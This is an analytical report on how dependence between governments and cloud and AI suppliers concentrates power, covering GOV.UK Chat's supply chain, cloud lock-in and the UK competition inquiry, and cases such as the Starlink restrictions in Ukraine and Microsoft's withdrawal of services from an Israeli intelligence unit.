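# Concentration of power through the fusion of state and corporate technology infrastructure: how to trace it, measure it and test the counterarguments

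## What fusion of state and corporate infrastructure means

State–corporate fusion is an arrangement in which a government and private firms each depend on the other's infrastructure or authority to carry out core functions. The idea could also apply to older industries such as arms or railways, but current interest in it comes from artificial intelligence (AI) and cloud computing, the renting of processing and storage in someone else's data centres. Armies, police forces and ministries increasingly run their work on cloud platforms and AI models that a few companies own. Those companies need governments for contracts, building permits, access to chips and legal protection. This dependence creates leverage, the ability to change another party's conduct by threatening to withhold, alter or attach conditions to something it needs. Firms and governments may gain leverage over each other, and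 together they may gain power over everyone else.

Private companies held public power long before computers. Singh and Reuel (2025) note in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that by the nineteenth century the British East India Company had its own army and governing structure and collected taxes. A cloud provider's position is harder to see and judge because it runs the machines officials use to govern, rather than ruling territory itself.

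### The AI supply chain behind one public service

The AI supply chain runs from minerals, chipmaking tools and chips through data centres and cloud services to models and applications. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a network of organisations, in which one organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and the recipient is downstream.

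GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about British government services, is a convenient example because its makers have published so much about it. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the civil service team behind the GOV.UK website, began work on it in 2023. In 2026 GDS opened it to all signed-in users of the government's mobile app, which then had 563,000 registered users, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a technical record of the pilot version in October 2025, with enough detail for an outsider to follow a question through the system.

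Suppose someone wants to know how to get a tax reference number. They enter the question in an app that civil servants wrote, on a phone with Apple's or Google's operating system. The app sends it to the government's own program, which runs on servers that GDS rents from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The program rejects questions that contain an email address or a card number and saves the others in an Amazon database. An Amazon model called Titan converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and Amazon's search software compares that list with some 700,000 passages from about 100,000 pages of official guidance. The closest passages go to Claude, a large language model (a system that generates text) from the American company Anthropic, and Claude drafts an answer from them. A language model then checks the draft for tone and for advice the service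 should not give. Staff later study the exchanges with BigQuery, a Google product.

The government therefore owns the guidance, the app and the program that ties the parts together, but not the machines or the models. It also controls the data, because Claude runs inside GDS's own Amazon account and only people with access to that account can read what users type.

DSIT's record lists no chips, so this account of the layers below the cloud relies on the general pattern for large models. Nvidia, an American designer of AI processors, took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. The processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside them and feed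 them data. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that three firms supply essentially all of this memory and that a single firm does close to 90% of the packaging that joins it to the processor. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that control over cloud access can also become a bottleneck, regardless of who owns the chips.

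Compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, also has few owners. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip purchases, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs attribute over two thirds to just three of these firms, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Epoch AI's estimate is safer to use because it rests on a published dataset of chip owners.

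Epoch AI noted in its newsletter that Anthropic, like its rival OpenAI, depends almost entirely on these large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, for its compute. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's financial backers. So if a British official lists Amazon and Anthropic as separate suppliers, the two are not fully independent sources of supply.

How much this matters depends on what GDS could replace. Earlier versions of the chatbot tested OpenAI's models, according to a minister's answer in the House of Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). GDS also tried open-source models and chose on accuracy and speed, as its product manager explained in the comments under Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). GDS can therefore swap the model, but Amazon is harder to replace. Although the first prototype used open-source tools,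 Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a later move to an application hosted by Amazon, which now supplies the database, the search index and access to Claude.

### Power, legal authority and effective control

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out its will despite resistance. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl offered a definition that is easier to test, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. To apply Dahl's definition, an assessor has to name the two parties and the conduct in question, then estimate what B would have done without A's influence. A ministry's decision to drop a planned rule because Amazon might withdraw a service is evidence of Amazon's power, but a decision to buy from Amazon because it made the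 best offer is not.

Dahl's test can miss a supplier's power when officials expect the supplier to object and so never propose a rule, because there is then no changed decision to point to. Weber's definition covers this case better, because a probability exists whether or not anyone acts on it. An assessor needs Dahl's test for incidents and Weber's definition for an ongoing position of power that has not yet produced one.

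Legal authority is the right to decide whether and how a system is used, while effective control is the practical ability to do so. Different parties can quickly come to hold each. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic responded a day later by suspending the models for all users (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Customers abroad lost access because of an order that their own governments had no part in. In July a committee of British MPs warned that foreign powers could remove Britain's access to key technologies (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, 2026).

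Effective control can also be split into the ability to stop a system and the ability to steer it. Amazon could in practice stop GOV.UK Chat, but it has no say over the official guidance that the answers are based on. GDS can do both, as long as its suppliers continue to provide their services.

### How fusion differs from its neighbours

In ordinary contracting, a public body buys something, keeps control of its decisions and can go to another seller next time. Privatisation moves an asset or service into private ownership, as Britain did with the water industry of England and Wales in 1989. Nationalisation moves an asset or service into public ownership, as Britain did with its coal mines in 1947. In state capture, private interests take over public decision-making by influencing rules, information or institutions. In South Africa, for example, a judicial inquiry found that the Gupta family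 had swayed appointments and state contracts under President Jacob Zuma.

Fusion differs from capture, nationalisation and privatisation in that neither the state nor the company could carry on its core work without the other. It requires no sale, seizure or corruption. Ownership may stay the same, and each contract may be lawful and sensible on its own. Fusion can still lead to the other arrangements. A supplier that becomes the government's only source of technical advice is well placed to capture it, and a government that can dictate a firm's products has some of the control that nationalisation would give it, without paying for the shares. Privatisation can also lead to fusion, when the state loses the staff who could have taken the work back.

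By this definition GOV.UK Chat is not a case of fusion. It makes no decisions about anyone, the ordinary search on GOV.UK remains available, and neither Amazon nor Anthropic would struggle without it. GDS is experimenting with AI that completes tasks for users as well as answering their questions. If that work grew until people could claim benefits or file taxes only through the same chain of suppliers, the state's half of the definition would be met. The firms' half would still be in doubt, because Amazon and Anthropic are American companies and the government they need most is that of the United States. Britain could end up heavily dependent on firms that hardly depend on it, and such one-sided dependence may well be worse for the weaker party than fusion.

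### Four directions of influence

Singh and Reuel sort relations between states and AI companies by who acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other side. They define power more broadly than Dahl, as the ability to influence, constrain or enable the other side's actions. They need the word "enable" because a company can strengthen a state without making it do anything against its will.

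| Direction | Typical means | Singh and Reuel's example |
|---|---|---|
| Firms strengthen states | Surveillance tools, military technology, more efficient services | The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models run in government services, censors politically sensitive topics as Beijing requires |
| Firms weaken states | Resisting regulation, threatening to relocate, keeping models closed to inspection | Russian operatives used Meta's platforms to interfere in the 2016 US election |
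| States strengthen firms | Subsidies, lighter rules, priority access to chips and energy | The Trump administration repealed its predecessor's AI safety order and backed Stargate, a data-centre venture worth up to $500 billion |
| States weaken firms | Antitrust cases, fines, export controls | The EU can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of annual turnover under its Digital Services Act |

Singh and Reuel at one point attribute the Stargate money to the US Department of Energy, but elsewhere describe a venture led by private investors such as SoftBank and Oracle. The second account is correct, which means the firms needed permission and political backing from Washington more than money. The Meta example is even weaker evidence of corporate power, because Russian agents carried out the interference. Singh and Reuel concede that they cannot tell whether such companies undermine states on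 purpose or merely serve as a channel for others.

Even so, the matrix shows that a gain for the state is not always a loss for "Big Tech", or the reverse, because in two of its four rows one side makes the other stronger. Neither side is a single actor. In 2026 the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while, according to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use one of its models in cyber operations. In The Nerd Reich's *AI Empire and Tech's Quest for Power*, the journalist Karen Hao describes a "tenuous alliance" in which government and industry each hope to end up directing the other.

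The matrix also leaves out everyone except the state and the company. A surveillance system can strengthen both the ministry that buys it and the company that sells it, while weakening the people under surveillance and the courts or newspapers that might have objected. Singh and Reuel count such a system as a gain for the state, though they accept that it may eventually leave the state dependent on its supplier. An assessor who tracked only the balance of power between the state and the company could judge it healthy while both became less accountable to the public.

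### Who is worried, and about what

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from opponents of corporate power. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that AI companies were trying to reduce their financial risk through government subsidies and steady public contracts, many of them with the military or the prison system. Hard Reset's introduction to an interview with Sarah West, the institute's co-director, went further, describing "exclusive procurement and land deals" that keep power among a few companies. The introduction cites no contracts, so the claim of exclusivity is best treated as an allegation to check against the contract for each deal.

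Stead and Hobbs, who study catastrophic risk, set three conditions for extreme AI-driven power concentration. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, they must use it to do so, and the result must be structurally entrenched and impossible to meaningfully contest or reverse. The power may be economic, political, military or control over what people know. A ministry that cannot leave its cloud provider falls far short of this definition, although Stead and Hobbs do list dependence on AI among the ways concentrated power could become permanent.

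These critics disagree largely about how capable AI must be to cause the harms they describe. AI Now holds that the harm is already present and would be there "whether or not the technology even works well". Stead and Hobbs's worst cases need systems capable enough to replace the officials, soldiers and workers whose cooperation rulers have always required. Evidence of a bad contract therefore supports AI Now's case but has little bearing on Stead and Hobbs's, which rapid progress in AI strengthens even where procurement is done properly.

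### What an assessor should ask

Six questions are enough to examine a particular arrangement without adopting either standpoint. They work best in this order, because the later ones may be unnecessary if the function is trivial. The answers here are for GOV.UK Chat.

1. Which function depends on the system? People use it to find official guidance, and they can still search the website without it.
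2. Which supplier provides each layer? Amazon, Anthropic and Google are on the public record, but the chips are not. Cen and colleagues offer a wider map, with about 9,700 organisations from over 13,000 public documents, though such documents omit private deals.
3. Who can stop the system or change it? GDS can do either. Amazon and Anthropic could withdraw what they supply, and the US government could order them to.
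4. At what cost, and to whom? Users would lose some convenience and the suppliers one modest customer. A threat to withdraw would gain them very little here.
5. How fast could a replacement come? GDS has already changed its language model once. The search index takes up only 36.9 gigabytes, so rebuilding it with a model other than Titan should be a modest job. Moving everything off Amazon would take longer.
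6. Who can hold the decider to account? Parliament can question ministers about GDS's choices, and has done so. It has no such hold over the US Commerce Department.

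## Finding where a government is locked in to a supplier

How quickly a government can replace a supplier depends largely on lock-in, where leaving is so difficult or expensive that the customer stays even when a rival is cheaper or better. Lock-in usually builds up over years, through choices that made sense to the officials who made them, and the contract may not mention it. An assessor therefore has to examine how the system works and who can run it, as well as the contract.

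### How lock-in builds

Suppose a benefits agency moves its case files from its own servers to a commercial cloud. Its developers could write software that would run anywhere, but the provider's ready-made database and search tools save them months of work. These tools have proprietary interfaces, sets of commands that only this provider's systems accept, so the agency will have to rewrite every program that uses them if it leaves. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the French cloud company OVHcloud told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that technical barriers were the most important obstacle to switching. OVHcloud competes with the large American providers and stands to gain from rules against them, but the CMA's own *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that differences in features and interfaces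 make it hard for customers to substitute one provider's services for another's.

Meanwhile, the stored data grows. The agency can usually export its case files, but their search indexes and access logs are harder to move. GOV.UK Chat's index, for example, works only with Amazon's Titan model. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Amazon Web Services (AWS) now publishes a register of the formats in which customers can export data from its 200-plus services, so an assessor can check the export options without the agency's help.

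Most providers have also charged egress fees for moving data out of their systems. An agency that leaves pays the fee once, but one that splits its work between two clouds pays whenever data crosses between them, which discourages it from keeping a second supplier ready. The CMA found that the fees affect small customers most, along with those that store a lot of data relative to what they spend.

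Software licences can tie an agency to one company's cloud before the agency has chosen a cloud supplier. Many public bodies bought Microsoft's programs long before they rented any servers, and in most cases they cannot use those licences on Amazon's or Google's cloud. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, found that licence restrictions had raised costs and reduced choice at six federal agencies, some of which had to buy licences again for cloud use (reported in *Infrastructural Capture*, Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025).

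An identity system controls which people and programs may open which files. Once thousands of caseworkers log in through a cloud provider's identity system, switching providers means recreating every permission, and a mistake could lock staff out or expose confidential files. This problem remains unsolved, and in November 2026 the CMA was still asking developers about identity management and about Kubernetes, an open-source program for running software across many machines, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

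Security accreditation makes switching suppliers slower and more expensive. Officials must approve a sensitive system before it goes live, and their approval covers only that system in that setting, so moving it to another supplier requires new tests and a new approval. Few providers have approved sites for classified work, so a cheaper rival may be unable to bid. The best guide to the likely delay is how long the agency's last approval took.

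Staff skills change more slowly. The agency trains its people on one provider's tools and recruits others who already know them. Then the engineers who built the old system retire, and contractors take over their work. By then the agency has lost the ability to move, and nobody there can judge whether a quoted price for moving is honest. Späth and Molinero Junior mention this shift of knowledge towards the supplier's platform in a single sentence and don't measure it. GOV.UK Chat is a counterexample, because civil servants wrote its central program.

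| Cause of lock-in | What to look for in the contract | What to look for in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary interfaces | Notice the supplier must give before it withdraws or changes a feature | Share of programs that call services only this supplier sells |
| Stored data | Ownership of logs and indexes as well as records; export formats and deadlines | A recent test in which staff restored the data somewhere else |
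| Egress fees | Free transfer on full or partial exit, and for how long | Volume of data held, and daily traffic between clouds |
| Software licences | The right to use existing licences on a rival's cloud, and the price there | Programs that run only on Windows Server or Microsoft's SQL Server database |
| Identity systems | The right to export user records and permissions | Whether logins would still work if the cloud account closed |
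| Security accreditation | Who owns the security evidence and may pass it to a successor | Safeguards that the supplier provides and a new host would have to match |
| Staff skills | Supplier-run training, and help with handover | Number of staff who have run a comparable system elsewhere |
| Loss of in-house engineers | Public ownership of source code and manuals | Whether the agency's own staff released a change without contractors in the past year |

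A trial move to another provider is better evidence of how easily an agency could leave its supplier than a written exit plan. Staff who have moved even one small service know roughly what a larger move would involve. If the agency has never tried, an assessor should treat its estimate of exit time (how long it needs to move a function without interrupting it) as a guess. The Pentagon's trouble replacing Claude in 2026 suggests that even a language model can be hard to remove.

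### What lock-in is worth to the supplier

An agency might knowingly stay with a more expensive supplier because moving would cost more than it would save. For example, if an agency pays £10m a year for a system it will retire in four years, and a rival offers an equivalent service for £8m a year, moving would save £2m a year, or £8m in total. If the move costs £9m, the agency is £1m better off staying.

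The incumbent can also work this out. The most it can charge above the rival's price without losing the customer is the switching cost divided by the years remaining:

£9m ÷ 4 = £2.25m a year

It could therefore raise its price from £10m to £10.25m, at which point the agency would be indifferent between staying and leaving.

If £0.5m of the £9m were an egress fee and a regulator abolished it, moving would cost £8.5m. That is still more than the £8m saving, so the agency would stay. The incumbent's maximum premium would fall only to £2.125m, which would slightly improve the agency's bargaining position.

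The decision would change if the switching cost fell by more than £1m or the system had longer to run. With five years remaining, the agency would save £10m, more than the £9m switching cost, and should move. The best time to leave is often when a system needs rebuilding anyway, because the agency will then have to spend much of the £9m whether it moves or not. A rival supplier could also pay part of the cost to win the contract.

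AI may make the largest difference to the cost of switching. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work at least somewhat. If rewriting software accounts for £4m of the £9m and coding agents cut that by a third, the total falls to about £7.7m and the agency gains by leaving. Coding agents would help much less with a licence restriction or a slow security approval.

The calculation leaves out interest and risk, both of which favour staying. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the £8m of savings is worth only about £7.3m today. It also assumes the incumbent can change only its price, but a supplier with £2.25m of room could instead let its service get worse or insist on terms the agency dislikes. The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. Späth and Molinero Junior report that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have offered the US government discounts of up to 75%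 on cloud services. To judge such an offer, an assessor needs to know what the agency will pay when the discount ends and what it would cost to leave by then.

### The UK cloud investigation

The CMA's investigation is useful because the regulator could demand evidence from the companies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, referred the cloud services market to the CMA in October 2023. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* warned that barriers to switching could let the market leaders entrench their positions. Four members of the CMA's independent panel ran the inquiry. According to the CMA's case page, *Cloud services market investigation*, they published market research and working papers, held hearings and consulted on provisional findings. They issued a final decision on 31 July 2025.

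UK customers spent £10.5bn on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published suppliers' market shares as ranges that cover the UK and the European Economic Area together. Microsoft and AWS each held 30–40% of the market for basic computing and storage, while Google held 5–10%. In the market for the tools that developers use to build and run applications, Microsoft held 20–30% and AWS 10–20%.

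The CMA found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed provider each year. This is weak evidence of lock-in on its own, because satisfied customers stay too. It is stronger alongside the finding that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, which strong competition would normally have reduced. The switching rate also covers all customers, public and private, so it doesn't measure how locked in a particular public body is. On the public sector, the CMA said only that Microsoft and AWS appeared to be the largest suppliers, as they were in the wider market.

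Microsoft's licence pricing was a separate concern. Amazon and Google pay Microsoft for the right to offer programs such as Windows Server on their clouds, and for some products they can pay more than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. A rival may then be unable to match Microsoft's offer even if it runs its data centres more cheaply. Some programs were also used far more on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, than on rival clouds, and the CMA attributed the gap at least partly to licensing.

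Participants in the CMA's research mostly saw no direct causal link between their use of Microsoft software and their choice of Azure, according to IT Pro's *CMA review reveals conflicting views on UK cloud competition*. The licences could still have influenced that choice, since a manager can choose the cheapest quote without knowing why it is cheapest. The case against the licences therefore rests more on prices and patterns of use than on customers' testimony.

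The panel concluded that concentration, barriers to switching and Microsoft's licensing each harmed competition. It found that free credits for new customers and discounts for customers who commit to a level of spending were not harming competition at the time. It also calculated that UK customers would be overpaying by about £500m a year if prices were 5% too high, but offered this as an illustration, not an estimate.

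### Voluntary commitments and what followed

The panel recommended that the CMA investigate whether to give Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services, a legal designation that lets the regulator impose rules on a company's conduct. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open that investigation for the time being, relying instead on voluntary steps by the two companies. It planned a separate investigation of Microsoft's business software, partly because it had seen no material progress on licensing.

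AWS and Microsoft agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for UK customers who switch, even if they move only one service. AWS had previously waived the fees for 90 days and Microsoft for 60. Both also agreed to charge no more than cost for moving data between clouds that a customer uses together, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. An agency that needs a year to move should check what it would pay after the 180 days.

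Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), an analysis by a London law firm, objected that no statutory framework exists for monitoring or enforcing the promises. If they fail, the CMA will have to begin the investigation it shelved. This weakness is serious, but it affects some promises more than others. AWS wrote its egress terms into UK contracts automatically and Microsoft undertook to amend its own, which gives customers rights they can enforce without the regulator. The promises to make the two clouds work better together lack that protection, and in the worked example the reduction in cost would have to come from them.

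By the time the CMA reviewed progress in October 2026, both companies had dropped the fees for leaving and had begun to connect their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). The regulator still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and move systems across clouds, and it planned another update for spring 2027.

On the same day, the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, which more than a million UK businesses and public bodies use (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). Microsoft disputes the CMA's view and says its products are open and work with others. *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, puts the annual cost to the public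 sector at £60m. However, the coalition's members include Google, which competes with Microsoft for the same customers. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027 (CMA, 2026, *Proposed decision*).

The European Union has gone further. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, its law on the largest online platforms. According to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood 2026), they have six months to comply with rules on moving data and switching between software services, and face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they do not. A separate EU law, the Data Act, abolishes switching fees from 2027. Both companies have agreed to extend to Britain the technical standards that emerge from the Data Act, but not their new duties as gatekeepers, so a British agency cannot assume that it will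 benefit from those duties.

### The privatisation–dependency loop

Competition regulators treat lock-in mainly as a matter of price and choice, but Späth and Molinero Junior argue that it also has political consequences. In what they call the privatisation–dependency loop, a government that outsources a function comes to depend on the supplier, which uses the political leverage this gives it to win more outsourcing. They think this loop is gradually moving the United States towards state capture.

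They contrast today's technology companies with two earlier kinds of corporate power. In the early twentieth century, the United Fruit Company built railways, ports and communications networks in Central America and intervened in the politics of several countries there. Oil companies such as Standard Oil and Royal Dutch Shell negotiated treaties and influenced military decisions, and a consortium held a 75-year concession over Iraq's oil. But the US government never needed United Fruit to run its departments, whereas cloud companies run the systems departments operate on. Cloud companies also work across every policy area and supply the tools officials use to understand events.

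The contrast with oil holds up well. Armies need fuel, but fuel from one refinery will usually do as well as fuel from another, whereas software written for one cloud may not run on the next. The comparison with United Fruit is weaker because it should consider the Central American governments, which depended on the company's railways and ports. Dependence on a foreign firm's infrastructure is therefore older than the argument suggests, though its spread to a government as powerful as that of the United States is new.

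Späth and Molinero Junior thoroughly document the outsourcing. The CIA signed a $600m cloud contract with AWS in 2013, and the Pentagon's current contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle allows up to $9bn of spending through 2028. They also have good evidence that outsourcing can create dependence. NASA relies mainly on SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, to take astronauts to the International Space Station, and SpaceX launched 83% of all spacecraft worldwide in 2024.

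The evidence on cloud computing is more mixed. Federal technology managers expected the share of agencies using a single cloud to fall from 60% to 35% within three years. Späth and Molinero Junior argue that using several clouds only spreads the dependence among more companies. That is true of dependence on the industry, but an agency that can move work to a second provider depends less on the first. Späth and Molinero Junior also expect AI to deepen lock-in, because an agency that changes models would have to retrain staff, recheck outputs and rebuild procedures. This is plausible for a system that assesses benefit claims, though GOV.UK Chat changed models without apparent difficulty.

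Their case is weaker when they argue that dependence gives a supplier political leverage. Their clearest example is the quarrel between Musk and President Trump in June 2025. Trump threatened to withdraw government money from Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule that NASA uses. But Musk dropped his threat within hours, and a month later Trump signed the budget bill that Musk had attacked. The episode fails Dahl's test for power and is better evidence that each man could hurt the other.

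Another of their examples is the GENIUS Act of 2025, which regulates digital currencies pegged to the dollar. They trace its terms to campaign donations and well-placed allies, and an industry can gain influence this way without running any government system. Meta was among the four largest corporate lobbying spenders in 2024, although it sold no cloud services.

The claim that leverage then wins more outsourcing is an inference. SpaceX's revenue from the Pentagon rose from about $200m in 2022 to a projected $3bn in 2025, as Musk's political influence grew. But SpaceX had also cut the cost of launches to about an eleventh of the Space Shuttle's, which would have won it contracts under any administration. The Pentagon has tried to limit its dependence by commissioning Starshield, a military satellite network that it will own and control, though it gave that contract to SpaceX too. An assessor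 would need procurement records showing that officials passed over a workable alternative because they feared how the incumbent would respond to establish this part of the loop.

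## Checking what a supplier can do with its position

Even a customer that cannot leave its supplier is exposed only to what that supplier is able to do. A company that sold a ministry a program on a disc twenty years ago may have no way to switch it off, however hard the program is to replace, while a cloud provider can close an account in minutes. An assessor should check for five powers separately, because a supplier may have some but not others.

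| Power | Access the supplier needs | What restrains it | Evidence of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the service | Control of the account, licence key or network | Notice periods and continuity clauses | One customer loses service while its neighbours keep theirs; internal orders |
| Degrade or alter it | The ability to change settings or send updates remotely | Performance guarantees; the customer's right to approve updates | Logs that show a sudden limit; different answers to a fixed set of test questions |
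| Set conditions of use | A licence or usage policy, and a way to enforce it | Negotiated terms that override the standard policy | Letters or emails after which an agency drops a planned use |
| Observe the government | Billing and usage records; for content, readable data or the encryption keys | Confidentiality clauses, data protection law, keys that only the customer holds | Access logs; a supplier that knows something it could have learned only from the system |
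| Shape what officials know and consider | Control of a tool that sorts or summarises information, or of data officials cannot get elsewhere | Audit rights, disclosure duties, independent research | Results that differ from a sample officials checked by hand |

Most legal restraints take effect only after a supplier has acted. A court might award damages for a breach of contract, but only months after the service stopped. Technical restraints such as customer-held keys work immediately, so an assessor should give them more weight where an interruption could kill people.

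### Starlink in the Ukraine war

Ukraine's army has relied since 2022 on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to connect its commanders, fly drones and aim artillery. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal (2025), Elon Musk told an engineer to cut coverage around Kherson on or about 30 September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Three people familiar with the order said staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official blamed the blackout for the army's failure to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, a town Ukraine later retook.

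SpaceX called the report inaccurate but identified no error. A few months earlier, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." Witnesses disagree about whether the outage lasted hours or days, but the three insiders' account fits what people near the front experienced, which makes a deliberate cut-off more likely than a fault. Musk's motive is less certain, though the insiders believed he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear strike, a fear some senior US officials shared.

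People often confuse this episode with another in Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off coverage there to prevent an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. Refusing to extend a service can also affect a battle, but it doesn't cut off troops who are already using it.

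On the morning of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones fitted with Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connections above 160 km/h. The limit fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Jamming or a software fault would be unlikely to produce a speed limit that changed like this. Such a limit can ground a fast drone while leaving a command post online, so whoever sets it can apply pressure in stages.

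SpaceX imposed the limit but may not have chosen to. *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (Meduza, 2026) reports that Reuters' unnamed sources traced the order to the White House, though one senior official said it did not come from the president. *New Starlink restrictions disrupt Ukrainian drone missions* (Katola, 2026) reports that an adviser in Kyiv linked the restrictions to the "political situation". Trump then claimed that the restrictions were over, but defence officials contradicted him in *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims* (Euronews, 2026). At the end of October, Khimich (2026), in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, still expected no quick resolution.

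SpaceX has also set conditions of use. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for drone attacks. By 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry had asked for US approval, and more than $1bn, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

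Ukraine's contractual protection is hard to judge. The Pentagon agreed in mid-2023 to pay for Starlink coverage in Ukraine, under a deal that the research firm Quilty Space values at $537m, but neither side disclosed the terms. Poland pays the subscriptions for about 25,000 more terminals. Ukraine's army may have no right to enforce any guarantees these agreements contain.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

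Microsoft's dispute with Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, shows how a supplier enforces its conditions of use and how much it can observe. Microsoft's standard terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 the company announced that it had so far found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). On 6 August The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Seven weeks later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

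The company reached this decision without opening the unit's files. According to Smith, it examined only its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, which showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. A cloud provider can therefore learn the scale, location and type of a government's activity without reading the content. Smith also said The Guardian's sources had provided information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Because those commitments are promises, an assessor should also find out who holds the encryption keys. A provider that holds them could read the files if it changed its mind or a court ordered it to.

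Accounts differ on how much the withdrawal hurt the unit. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes of calls, and that the unit appears to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that Israeli officials told reporters they had backed up the data and lost no operational capability. But The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* cites a document from an American criminal case in which the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reported that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original recordings of a suspect's calls since September 2025. Both accounts could be true if the unit saved its main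 archive but left other material behind.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed the findings in 2026 and promised stricter checks before the company signs national security contracts. The Decoder notes that the investigators never examined the military data. Microsoft's evidence therefore supports parts of The Guardian's story but does not establish what the recordings contained or how the unit used them.

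A government with enough bargaining power can remove such conditions before it signs. Israel's $1.2bn cloud contract with Google and Amazon, known as Project Nimbus, reportedly bars both companies from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks their usual terms. Leaked finance ministry documents describe heavy financial penalties for imposing such restrictions, according to an investigation by +972 Magazine and its partners that The Wire republished. The contract also reportedly requires the companies to send Israel a coded payment if a foreign authority secretly obtains its data, for example 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose dialling code is +1. Google and Amazon deny evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry says the suggestion that it makes companies break the law is baseless.

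### Palantir and the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is a command platform that the US military uses to choose targets. It combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and uses AI tools to turn it into recommendations. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Palantir, a data analytics company, took over the programme after Google left. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that taxpayers funded the system's development but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military and its allies. They argue that a military that rents its AI has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind life-and-death decisions.

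The kind of licence that covers each part of Maven matters more than who owns it. American defence contractors generally keep ownership of software they write with public money, and the government receives a licence. When public money pays for all the development, that licence normally lets the government have another company modify the code. When the Pentagon buys a commercial product, it usually gets only the seller's ordinary terms.

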